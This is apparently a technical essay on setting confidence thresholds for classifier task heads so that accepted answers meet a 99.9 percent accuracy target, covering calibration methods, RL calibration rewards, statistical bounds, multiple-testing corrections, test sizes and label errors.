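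Temperature scaling can change which of two answers has the higher confidence. For example, in a ten-class problem, one answer might have a confidence of 0.9991, with the rest shared equally among the other nine classes, while another has a confidence of 0.9990, with nearly all the rest on a single class. At a temperature of 2, the first falls to about 0.917 and the second only to 0.969. Dividing the logits by 2 raises small probabilities relative to large ones, which lowers the top confidence more when the rest is spread over nine classes than when it is concentrated on one. Developers should therefore rerun the risk-coverage curve after temperature scaling, because the system may accept different answers at the same coverage.

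Temperature scaling's reputation is based on averages. *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* calls it the method to beat, and Guo and colleagues found it as good as more complex corrections on many datasets. But *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* cites later work by Kumar and colleagues showing that models corrected this way are less well calibrated than reported, because binned measurements underestimate the error. Kumar and colleagues proposed binning the scores after rescaling them, which leaves a limited number of confidence levels. A tester can check each level, but all answers within a level get the same score.

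A developer could fit the correction only to answers near the threshold, but those answers would include very few errors to learn from, about four in 4,000 if the model just meets the 99.9 percent target.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues instead changed the reward during reinforcement learning. Their method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model write an answer followed by a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

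R = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.5, the reward is 0.75 if the answer is right and −0.25 if it is wrong.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

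The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore can't gain by choosing a worse answer whose probability is easier to state.

If the reward used log loss instead of the Brier score, a model would earn more reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 whenever its best answer was less than about 65 percent likely to be right. The wrong answer would earn 0, while an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty has an upper limit.

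That limit also makes the reward weak at the high confidences a strict gate relies on. If a model states 0.999 for answers that are right 99 percent of the time, the Brier term gives it an expected reward only 0.00008 lower per answer than stating 0.99 would. With log loss, the difference would be about 0.014, roughly 170 times as large. Stating the true probability still earns the highest expected reward near 1, but the Brier term gives training very little signal to correct the overconfidence.

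In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant paragraphs removed, then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, six others | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
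| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Part of the gain came from having the model write about its uncertainty before stating a number. Without that step, the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.09, but responses were less than half as long. Adding the same step to the model trained only on whether its answers were right or wrong barely helped, and its ECE was still 0.34.

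MIT EECS reports in *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90 percent. That figure fits HotpotQA, but on the other six collections the error fell by about half. One of the researchers says in the article that ordinary reinforcement learning actively hurts calibration. The table supports this for the unfamiliar questions, but on HotpotQA ordinary reinforcement learning reduced calibration error, probably because the model became more accurate.

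Damani and colleagues used ten bins and didn't report errors above a strict threshold. Their model was wrong on 38 percent of HotpotQA questions. By the formula in the previous section, it would have to accept correct answers at about 610 times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones to meet the 99.9 percent target. An AUROC of 0.69 doesn't rule that out, but it gives little reason to expect it.

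Yaldiz and colleagues adjusted the probability of the final answer token rather than a confidence number stated by the model. Their training pushes this probability towards 1 after correct reasoning and towards an even split between the options after incorrect reasoning. For their smallest model on the common-sense questions, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 24.4 to 16.0 percent with no loss of accuracy.

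However, the even split makes this method slightly overconfident. With two options, an answer that is right 99.8 percent of the time has an ideal training target of 0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.999. Even if training succeeded perfectly, a threshold of 0.999 would accept answers that are wrong 0.2 percent of the time, twice the permitted rate. The score would need a further correction or a higher threshold.

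### When a model rarely states low confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward the confidence scores that a model outputs. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each score is limited by how often the model outputs it. A model that almost always outputs 0.95 therefore gets little training signal for 0.6, even if 0.6 would earn a better reward.

One paper reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model's confidence mostly shifted between a few high values. From an easier to a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1 percent but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7 percent. The AUROC finding needs some care, because the same paper reports a higher average AUROC on eight maths benchmarks after RLCR, 0.824 compared with 0.719 for the original model.

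CalibSFT aims to correct confidence scores with a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of correct answers and its own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, which averages to the true rate of 0.6. The training uses each target value equally often, so that the model practises giving low confidences too. The model learns confidence from all responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

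Starting RLCR from this point lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on maths and from 0.694 to 0.713 on other subjects. The same starting point also improved calibration with four other reinforcement-learning methods.

The targets are too coarse for a 99.9 percent gate. A response gets a target of 1 if all 50 answers to its question are correct, but a model with a 98 percent chance of answering correctly will get all 50 right more than a third of the time. An operator would still have to check the resulting confidence scores near 1 on new labelled cases before using them.

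### Rewards for declining to answer

Another approach uses rewards to teach the model when to say "I don't know", instead of asking it for a number. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested this on Qwen3-14B. For a requested threshold t, a correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and declining earned nothing. This is the penalty from the earlier section, rescaled, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.999, a correct answer earns only 0.001, so the model gives up almost nothing by always declining.

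Twelve training runs with variants of this reward produced no consistent improvement. A separate selector worked better. The researchers trained it on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which were correct, then corrected its scores with Platt scaling. They compared it with the original model's judgement of whether each answer was true, corrected in the same way. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and cut the error rate among the answers it released from 23.0 to 14.5 percent.

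The researchers fitted the selector only on TriviaQA. On a second question set, NQ-Open, it beat the baseline but still scored worse than declining every question would have. The highest threshold they tested was 0.95, which allows fifty times as many errors as 0.999.

Zong and colleagues left the model unchanged and described the rewards in the prompt as 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. They also asked the model for a confidence score and added instructions about honesty and evidence. Averaged over three models, this prompt was better at filtering out wrong answers than a threshold on stated confidence at the same coverage.

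With these rewards, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 70 percent, so at most 30 percent of the answers given should be wrong. GPT-5 mini answered 56 percent of the questions and got 35.5 percent of those wrong. A plain threshold on its stated confidence did slightly better, with 32.3 percent wrong. Stating a penalty in the prompt can make a model more selective, but it doesn't reliably keep the error rate to even 30 percent.

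## How is a threshold set for each task head?

Two heads can have very different error rates at a confidence of 0.998, even if they share a network. In the support-ticket example, one head picks a team, and the others judge urgency, mood and whether the customer wants a refund. Mood is partly a matter of opinion, so careful people would label some tickets differently. The team head chooses among twelve teams, some of which may handle nearly the same problems, so it has eleven possible wrong answers on each ticket, compared with one for the refund head. The company may also have years of routed tickets to train the team head on, but only a few thousand with a mood label.

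Base rates also affect the choice of threshold. If 2 percent of customers ask for a refund, a head that always answers "no" is right 98 percent of the time. A trained head's confident "no" answers can therefore easily be 99.9 percent correct while its confident "yes" answers are much less reliable. Because "yes" is rare, testing both answers together would hardly reveal the problem, so the designer may want a separate threshold for each. Some errors also do less harm than others, and by Chow's rule a less harmful error justifies a lower threshold.

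Coverage therefore varies between tasks even when the model, the score and the target stay the same. At a 5 percent error limit, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* accepted 72 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions and 39 percent of its answers to commonsense questions.

### The procedure

For each head, the developer takes these steps in order:

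1. Fix the error limit, the level of statistical confidence, the minimum coverage and a short list of candidate thresholds.
2. Correct the head's confidence on a calibration set, for example by temperature scaling.
3. Run the head on separate labelled cases and count the accepted answers and the errors among them at each candidate threshold.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold.
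5. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit, provided that every stricter threshold on the list also passes.
6. Freeze the model, the correction and the threshold, and repeat the count on cases that nobody has used so far.

The second step, correcting the confidence scores, is optional in principle because a threshold chosen from labelled cases depends only on how the head ranks its answers. But correction makes it easier to list sensible candidate thresholds, since a corrected score of 0.998 corresponds to roughly 99.8 percent accuracy.

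The third step needs separate data because a correction can hide errors in the data used to fit it. After isotonic regression, for example, every answer in that data that meets a threshold of 1 is guaranteed to be correct, however unreliable the head is.

### A head with 20,000 labelled cases

Suppose the error limit is 0.1 percent, the statistical confidence is 95 percent and the minimum coverage is 30 percent. The hypothetical task head below has 20,000 labelled cases for the third step.

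| Threshold | Accepted | Coverage | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 5,000 | 25% | 0 | 0% | 0.06% | Yes |
| 0.998 | 7,000 | 35% | 2 | 0.03% | 0.09% | Yes |
| 0.995 | 9,000 | 45% | 5 | 0.06% | 0.12% | No |
| 0.99 | 12,000 | 60% | 15 | 0.13% | 0.19% | No |

The developer should choose 0.998 rather than 0.995. At 0.995, the head made five errors in 9,000 answers, which is little more than half the limit. That result doesn't show with 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below 0.1 percent, because a head with a true rate of 0.1 percent would make nine errors on average and five or fewer about 12 percent of the time.

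The threshold of 0.995 may still be safe. If the developer labelled twice as many cases and found the same error rate (10 errors in 18,000 accepted answers), the upper bound would fall to 0.094 percent and 0.995 would pass.

The sixth step repeats the count at 0.998 on new cases. If the head again accepts 7,000 answers, it passes with two errors and fails with three, because three errors give an upper bound of 0.11 percent. Even if its true error rate is the 0.03 percent observed earlier, it would fail about a third of the time. A larger confirmation set makes such a failure less likely. The developer can't keep drawing new sets until the head passes, because each attempt gives a bad head another chance to pass by chance.

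Geifman and El-Yaniv also checked their threshold on held-out data. They split the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, into halves of about 5,000 and used one half to choose a threshold for a 1 percent error limit. On the other half, the threshold accepted 79 percent of the answers, and 0.92 percent of those were wrong. This result is within the limit but doesn't independently confirm that the true error rate is, since about 36 errors in 3,900 accepted answers give a 95 percent upper bound of 1.2 percent.

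### The Clopper-Pearson bound

The upper bounds in the table come from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose the head makes k errors in n accepted answers. The upper bound is the error rate r at which the chance of making k errors or fewer is exactly δ, here 5 percent:

Σ C(n, j) r^j (1 − r)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n answers are wrong. If the true error rate were higher than r, an error count this low would occur less than 5 percent of the time. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r is about 3/n. For 5,000 accepted answers, r is about 0.06 percent.

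Many statistics packages return a two-sided 95 percent interval by default, and its upper end is a one-sided 97.5 percent bound. At a threshold of 0.998, that bound on the error rate would be 0.103 percent, which is above the 0.1 percent limit, so the head would fail. A one-sided 95 percent bound is enough for the gate, because an error rate lower than expected does no harm.

Some methods instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which has a simple formula but makes little use of the fact that errors are rare:

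upper bound = k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With no errors in 5,000 answers, this bound is 1.7 percent, almost thirty times the Clopper-Pearson bound. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 1.5 million accepted answers with no errors.

The choice of bound can decide whether any threshold passes. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention* tried both bounds on 100 random splits of the same data. With Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense questions and a 5 percent limit, no threshold passed on any split under Hoeffding's bound, while at least one passed on every split under Clopper-Pearson. The bound caused the failures here, although the paper attributes such failures to the model and its uncertainty score.

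### Why choosing among thresholds needs a correction

A 95 percent bound has at most a 5 percent chance of being too low at one threshold fixed in advance. If the developer tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, each added threshold gives a head whose error rate is too high another chance to pass. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false pass could reach 64 percent. The real tests overlap, because every answer accepted at 0.999 is also accepted at 0.998, so the risk is smaller but still above 5 percent.

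*Split Fixed Sequence Testing for Precision Control under Multiple Testing*, an example in the documentation of the Python library MAPIE, shows how a threshold chosen without any safeguard can miss its target. The example uses artificial data and requires 80 percent of a classifier's positive answers to be correct. The simplest rule tests 100 thresholds on 500 labelled cases and picks the one whose accuracy is just above the target. The chosen threshold gave 80.7 percent accuracy on those cases and 76.9 percent on 1,000 new ones. This rule has two faults: it treats the observed accuracy as the true accuracy, and it selects a favourable result from many thresholds.

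*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice into a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the true error rate exceeds the limit. The p-value is the largest probability of seeing so few errors if the hypothesis were true, so a small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe. For the head above, the p-values are 0.7, 3.0, 12 and 84 percent, from the strictest threshold to the loosest. The developer then needs a rule that keeps the chance of approving any unsafe threshold at or below 5 percent.

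The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of thresholds. With four thresholds, each p-value must be at most 1.25 percent, so only 0.999 passes. The upper bound at 0.998 rises to 0.116 percent. Since 0.999 has only 25 percent coverage, the head would miss the 30 percent minimum and fail the gate. Holm's version is a little less strict, because it divides by four for the smallest p-value, three for the next and so on. But 0.998 would still need a p-value of at most 1.67 percent, so the result is the same.

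Fixed-sequence testing avoids this loss. The developer sets the order of the thresholds in advance, normally from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 5 percent level and stops at the first failure. Here 0.999 and 0.998 pass and 0.995 fails, so the developer never tests 0.99. The developer can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates give the same rule for selective classification.

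The first threshold tested has to accept enough answers to be able to pass, about 3,000 without error for this limit. If the list had begun at 0.9999 and the head had accepted 2,000 answers there without error, the upper bound would have been 0.15 percent, and the procedure would have stopped at once without approving any threshold. The developer can use the calibration set to estimate how many answers a threshold will accept, before looking at the cases reserved for choosing the threshold.

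Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that fixed-sequence testing is valid for any order of thresholds that the developer sets without looking at the data used for the tests. This contradicts MAPIE's claim that the plain version can't be applied here because accuracy doesn't always rise with the threshold. An uneven accuracy curve can make the procedure stop too early, which reduces coverage but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. MAPIE's alternative can recover some of that coverage by learning a good order from a separate part of the data. In MAPIE's example, the resulting threshold was 81.5 percent accurate on new cases, closer to the 80 percent target than Bonferroni's 85.6 percent.

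Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for the search differently. They use binary search to find the threshold and divide δ by the number of steps. With 20,000 cases, the search takes 15 steps, so each test has a 0.33 percent chance of a false pass. The head would then need about 5,700 accepted answers without error.

The proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but the errors at one step determine the next threshold. This is harmless if the true error rate never rises as the threshold goes up. It leaves a gap in the proof for models like EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose most confident answers were less reliable than those with slightly lower confidence.

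### Do SafeGround and CIC prove their guarantees?

*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) applies a confidence gate to models that operate a computer by clicking on the screen, where a wrong click might approve a payment. It samples ten click positions for each instruction and defers if they are too scattered. To set the threshold, it calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound at every uncertainty score in the labelled data and keeps the most permissive score whose bound meets the target.

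The paper's proof covers only a single fixed threshold, but the algorithm tests hundreds of thresholds, each at the full 5 percent level, and keeps testing after one fails. Wang and colleagues cite *Learn then Test* but use neither a Bonferroni correction nor the stopping rule, so the guarantee they state for the chosen threshold doesn't follow from their proof.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention* proves a guarantee for its method, CIC (confidence-interval-based calibration), when a list of K thresholds is fixed in advance and δ is divided by K. That theorem is sound if the labelled cases are independent. But the paper's algorithm searches all observed scores with the full δ. The paper justifies this as fixed-sequence testing, yet the algorithm doesn't stop at the first failure, as such testing requires. The paper also acknowledges that the exact guarantee is cleanest for a fixed list or with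 an extra correction.

If the 3,000 answers between 0.99 and 0.995 in the worked example had contained no errors, the head would have made five errors in 12,000 answers at 0.99, with an upper bound of 0.088 percent on its error rate. Both algorithms would then accept 0.99 even though 0.995 failed, while fixed-sequence testing would stay at 0.998.

The extra risk is moderate. If a head's true error rate is just above 0.1 percent at every threshold, it should never pass. But an algorithm that scans 20,000 of its answers one by one in this way finds a passing threshold about 17 percent of the time, instead of at most 5 percent.

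The experiments don't settle whether this matters in practice. SafeGround's average error rates stayed below their limits over 100 random divisions of the data, but those limits were between 34 and 50 percent, and an average doesn't show how often individual thresholds exceeded them. CIC's averages were also mostly below their limits. One exception was Vicuna 13B on commonsense questions with a 5 percent limit, where the algorithm found a threshold in only 14 of 100 divisions and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5 percent. When thresholds rarely pass, those that do are more likely to have passed by luck. A valid procedure can also produce a few such cases, so this doesn't prove the procedure is faulty.

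Both methods are easy to repair. The developer can set a list of thresholds in advance, test them in order, and stop at the first failure, or use the algorithm to select one threshold and then test it on new data. The second option needs no correction for the search because the developer tests only one threshold on the new data.

### A head for which no threshold passes

Suppose the mood head also has 20,000 labelled cases.

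| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 4,000 | 9 | 0.23% | 0.39% |
| 0.998 | 6,000 | 17 | 0.28% | 0.42% |
| 0.995 | 8,000 | 31 | 0.39% | 0.52% |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 60 | 0.60% | 0.74% |

None of these thresholds meets the 0.1 percent error limit. A stricter one probably won't either if the head's 2,000 most confident answers contain four errors.

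A developer who used one threshold for both heads and pooled their answers could easily miss this result. At a threshold of 0.999, the two heads together make nine errors in 9,000 accepted answers, all from the mood head, for an observed error rate of exactly 0.1 percent.

More labelled data would help the first head at 0.995, where the only problem is too little evidence. It probably wouldn't help the mood head, because the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on its error rate at 0.999 is 0.12 percent, already above the 0.1 percent limit.

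The simplest solution is to defer every answer from this head, so that a person reads the customer's mood while the other heads still act and save work. The developer could also make the question easier, for example by replacing the four-step mood scale with a yes-or-no question about whether the customer is angry. Otherwise the head needs more training or a score that ranks its answers better. Any of these changes requires a new test on new cases.

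A looser limit may be reasonable if a mistake about mood does little harm. With a limit of 0.5 percent, the head would pass at a threshold of 0.998 with 30 percent coverage. But the designer should base the limit on how much harm an error would do, because a limit loosened until the head passes no longer protects anyone.

A stronger model can also take over the deferred cases. Wang and colleagues tested this with Holo1.5-7B and Gemini 3 Pro, which clicked correctly 52.4 and 53.3 percent of the time on their own. When Holo handled the cases it was most certain about and Gemini handled the rest, accuracy rose to 58.7 percent, so the two models' mistakes were partly different. About four in ten clicks were still wrong, and the error guarantee applies only to the clicks that Holo handled. For another model, GTA1-7B, no threshold met even a 42 percent error limit.

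### What the guarantee covers

For the first head, a procedure like this is guaranteed to have at most a 5 percent chance of choosing a threshold at which more than 0.1 percent of accepted answers are wrong. This chance comes from the random selection of labelled cases. If the procedure does choose such a threshold, the true error rate could be slightly or far above the limit.

The 0.1 percent limit is an average over that head's accepted answers, so it doesn't apply to each answer or subgroup. An operator who needs the limit to hold for tickets in Portuguese, for example, has to test those tickets separately, with enough of them to calculate a useful bound.

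The calculation also assumes that the labelled cases are independent and come from the same source as the cases in use. Ten nearly identical tickets from one customer add little more evidence than one, but the formula counts them as ten. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention* states a weaker condition, exchangeability, which requires only that the order of the cases carries no information, but its proof relies on independence.

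Ordinary conformal prediction instead guarantees that a set of answers contains the true one with a probability of at least 1 − α, on average over both labelled and new cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe its usual form with about 500 labelled cases. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The method finds a cut-off q that a share of roughly 1 − α of these scores don't exceed. For a new case, it returns every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

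The guarantee covers all sets together, so the error rate can be higher among sets that contain only one answer. Suppose 99.9 percent of 10,000 sets contain the true answer, which leaves 10 that don't. If 2,000 sets contain a single answer and all 10 misses are among them, a system that acts on those 2,000 answers has an error rate of 0.5 percent, five times the limit. A designer who wants to act on single-answer sets has to treat them as accepted answers and count their errors in the same way as above.

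### Several heads at once

Suppose a system processes a ticket automatically only if ten heads have all answered, and each head is right 99.9 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten are right with a probability of

0.999^10 = 0.990

About one ticket in a hundred then contains an error. If the heads tend to fail on the same tickets, fewer tickets contain errors. The share of completely correct tickets can range from 99.0 percent, if no two heads ever fail on the same ticket, to 99.9 percent, if all the heads fail together. Independence is therefore very close to the worst case. If the heads fail independently, each would have to be right about 99.99 percent of the time for 99.9 percent of tickets to be completely correct.

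These figures assume that each head's error rate is the same on the tickets that all ten heads accept as on the other tickets it accepts. To avoid that assumption, the developer can test the ten answers as one, accepting the combined answer only if every head's confidence reaches its threshold and counting it as wrong if any head is wrong. The threshold procedure then applies to the combined answer. But coverage may be very low. If each head accepted 35 percent of tickets independently of the others, all ten would accept only about 3 tickets in 100,000. In practice, easy tickets are probably easy for several heads, which would raise that number.

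When a developer tests several heads, each test needs a higher confidence level. Suppose ten heads all have true error rates just above the limit, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. To be 95 percent confident that every approved head meets its limit, the developer can test each at 99.5 percent confidence, which divides the allowed 5 percent chance of a wrong approval by ten. This works even if the results aren't independent because all the heads use the same labelled tickets.

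At the stricter level, the first head's upper bound rises to 0.106 percent for a threshold of 0.999 and 0.132 percent for 0.998, so neither threshold passes, even though the head made no errors at 0.999. To pass, it would need about 5,300 accepted answers without error.

The developer does not need to divide the 5 percent error allowance by ten if it releases either all ten heads or none. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to test several error rates at once by using the largest of their p-values. For ten thresholds frozen before the confirmation step, this means that every head must pass at 95 percent confidence. A system with a bad head can get through only if that head passes, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

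But good systems will often fail such a test. A head like the first one passes a confirmation with 7,000 accepted answers about two thirds of the time. If the results of ten such heads were independent, all ten would pass only about 2 percent of the time. If the developer then releases only the heads that passed, the exception no longer applies and each head needs the 99.5 percent level.

One head's threshold can also change which cases another head receives. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested an object detector with separate thresholds for finding, outlining and naming objects. They had to choose all three together because the first threshold determines which objects the other two apply to. Similarly, if the refund head receives only tickets that the routing head has sent to billing, a new routing threshold changes which tickets reach the refund head, so the refund threshold needs to be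 tested again.

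## How much test data does a 99.9 percent claim need?

The smallest test that can support the claim is one in which a task head makes no errors. Suppose the true error rate among its accepted answers is exactly 0.1 percent. If the answers are independent, the chance that n of them are all correct is 0.999^n. For 95 percent confidence, n has to be large enough that this would happen at most 5 percent of the time:

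0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2

The head therefore needs 2,995 accepted answers without an error. If its true error rate were above 0.1 percent, that many correct answers in a row would be even less likely than at exactly 0.1 percent.

Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, dividing 3 by any small error limit gives a quick estimate of the test size needed for 95 percent confidence. The error limit affects the test size much more than the confidence level does. With a limit of 0.1 percent, the head needs 4,603 accepted answers at 99 percent confidence and 2,302 at 90 percent. Raising the limit to 1 percent would reduce the number to 299 at 95 percent confidence. Reliability engineers plan tests of physical products in the same way. *E3291-21* (2022), a guide from the standards organisation ASTM, uses the same four quantities: sample size, number of failures allowed, reliability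 and confidence.

Only accepted answers count toward the test, so at 40 percent coverage the head has to process about 7,490 cases to produce 2,995 accepted answers. If the developer has already frozen the threshold, nobody needs to label the deferred cases for this test. Measuring coverage doesn't require labels either, and 7,490 cases are enough to estimate it to within about one percentage point.

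If ten heads share the 5 percent allowance equally, as in the previous section, each must satisfy 0.999^n ≤ 0.005. Each head then needs 5,296 accepted answers without an error, or about 13,240 labelled cases at 40 percent coverage. That is 77 percent more than a head tested alone would need. All ten can use the same 13,240 tickets, but each ticket then needs up to ten labels.

### The chance that a good head fails

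A head with a true error rate of 0.05 percent makes half the errors the target allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance (0.9995^2,995) of passing the zero-error test on 2,995 examples.

The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) uses the standard terms producer's risk, for the chance of rejecting a good product, and consumer's risk, for the chance of accepting a bad one. The zero-error test limits the consumer's risk to 5 percent, but the producer's risk for this head is 78 percent.

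A larger test can allow some errors and still limit the consumer's risk to 5 percent.

| Errors allowed | Accepted answers needed | Cases at 40% coverage | Chance of passing, true error 0.05% | Chance of passing, true error 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 7,488 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 11,855 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 15,735 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 26,278 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 19,439 | 48,598 | 82% | over 99.9% |

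A head with a 0.05 percent error rate needs more than six times the minimum test data to have a four-in-five chance of passing. A head with a 0.01 percent error rate has almost as good a chance of passing the smallest test. A head that only just meets the target, with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, fails each of these tests 95 percent of the time. In practice, a developer has to build a head that is considerably better than 99.9 percent correct to show that it meets the target.

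The developer can use an error rate estimated from earlier data to choose a row, but must choose before the test begins. Suppose the developer starts with a test that allows no errors, extends it to 4,742 answers if one occurs, and extends it again to 6,294 if a second occurs. Each stage on its own matches a row of the table, but together they give a head with a true error rate of 0.1 percent about a 9 percent chance of passing, instead of 5 percent.

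### Repeated attempts

Starting again with new cases after each failure is riskier still. A head with a true error rate of 0.11 percent should fail, and it passes a single zero-error test only about 4 percent of the time. If the developer repeats the test with 2,995 new accepted answers each time, the chance that it passes at least once in twenty attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.037)^20 = 0.53

Heads with error rates just above the limit are the most likely to pass when they should fail, but a head with an error rate of 0.2 percent has only about a 5 percent chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts.

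Repeated attempts can be hard to recognise. A developer might train twenty versions of a head, test each one once and release whichever passes. If all twenty have an error rate of 0.11 percent and each is tested on its own cases, the chance of releasing a head that falls short of 99.9 percent is again 53 percent. A report on the released version alone would show 2,995 correct answers and no errors.

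One remedy is to divide the 5 percent allowance among the attempts in advance. The developer could use half of it on the first attempt, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, so the total would never exceed 5 percent, however many attempts there are. The first attempt would need 3,688 accepted answers without an error, the second 4,380 and the third 5,073.

Retraining the head between attempts may improve it, but the cases that revealed its errors can no longer serve as independent evidence. Improvement also tends to slow down. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control program whose developers fixed a fault after each failure. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Faults that cause frequent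 failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them reduces the failure rate less. Conventional software differs from a trained model, but a head's common mistakes also show up before its rare ones.

### When the reference labels are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the tester knows the right answer to every case. Suppose that 0.5 percent of the reference labels are wrong. A perfect model would disagree with all of these labels and appear to have an error rate of 0.5 percent, five times the limit. In a test of 2,995 accepted answers, it would appear to make about 15 errors. A perfect model would have at least a 90 percent chance of passing the zero-error test only if no more than about one label in 28,000 were wrong.

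Few datasets are likely to be that clean. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels in ten widely used datasets were wrong. They used an algorithm to flag labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged case, or a random sample of flagged cases for the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

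| Dataset | Content | Labels found to be wrong | Multiple of the 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, ten classes | 0.54% | 5.4 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% | 29 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% | 58 |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% (estimate) | 101 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested on CIFAR-10 with a selective error limit of 1 percent, and about 0.5 percent of the test labels were wrong. With a limit of 0.1 percent, even a perfect classifier would fail when graded against the original labels. The MNIST labels are much better, but their error rate is still above 0.1 percent.

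A high-confidence gate accepts mainly easy cases, which people also tend to label correctly, so the rate of label errors among accepted answers could be lower than these averages. But when a good model confidently disagrees with a label, the label has a substantial chance of being wrong. On average across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51 percent of the label errors that the algorithm had flagged.

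### Checking only the disagreements

The obvious response is to re-examine every accepted answer that disagrees with its label. This takes little work because there are few such answers, and it keeps label errors from being counted as model errors. It misses cases where the model and the label are wrong in the same way.

Suppose a head gets 8 of its 7,000 accepted answers wrong, and 35 of the reference labels for those 7,000 answers are wrong. The head learned from labels by the same clerks, so in 6 of its 8 errors the reference label contains the same mistake. The tester sees 31 disagreements: 29 correct answers with wrong labels and 2 real errors. After the tester corrects those 29 labels, the head appears to have 2 errors in 7,000 answers, which is few enough to pass. Its actual error rate in the sample is 0.11 percent, above the limit.

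Such a check missed many problems in ImageNet. When experts reviewed a random sample of images that the algorithm had not flagged, they found problems with 16 percent of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore raised their estimate of the share of wrong labels from 6 to about 20 percent. More than half of the problems were images that showed two classes, so both answers were defensible. But even the 3.2 percent with a clear correction would be far too many for a 99.9 percent claim.

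Models can also learn the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on the mislabelled ImageNet images that had a clear correction. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce systematic labelling errors more closely. If so, errors shared by the model and the labels could be a particular problem for the accurate models most likely to meet a strict accuracy requirement.

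More recent work on language models has the same limitation. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen benchmarks that developers had largely stopped using because models already scored well on them. They gave each question to several language models and inspected it by hand if any model's answer differed from the reference answer. They note that the number of errors they found is a lower bound, because they would miss a flawed question if every model agreed with the reference answer.

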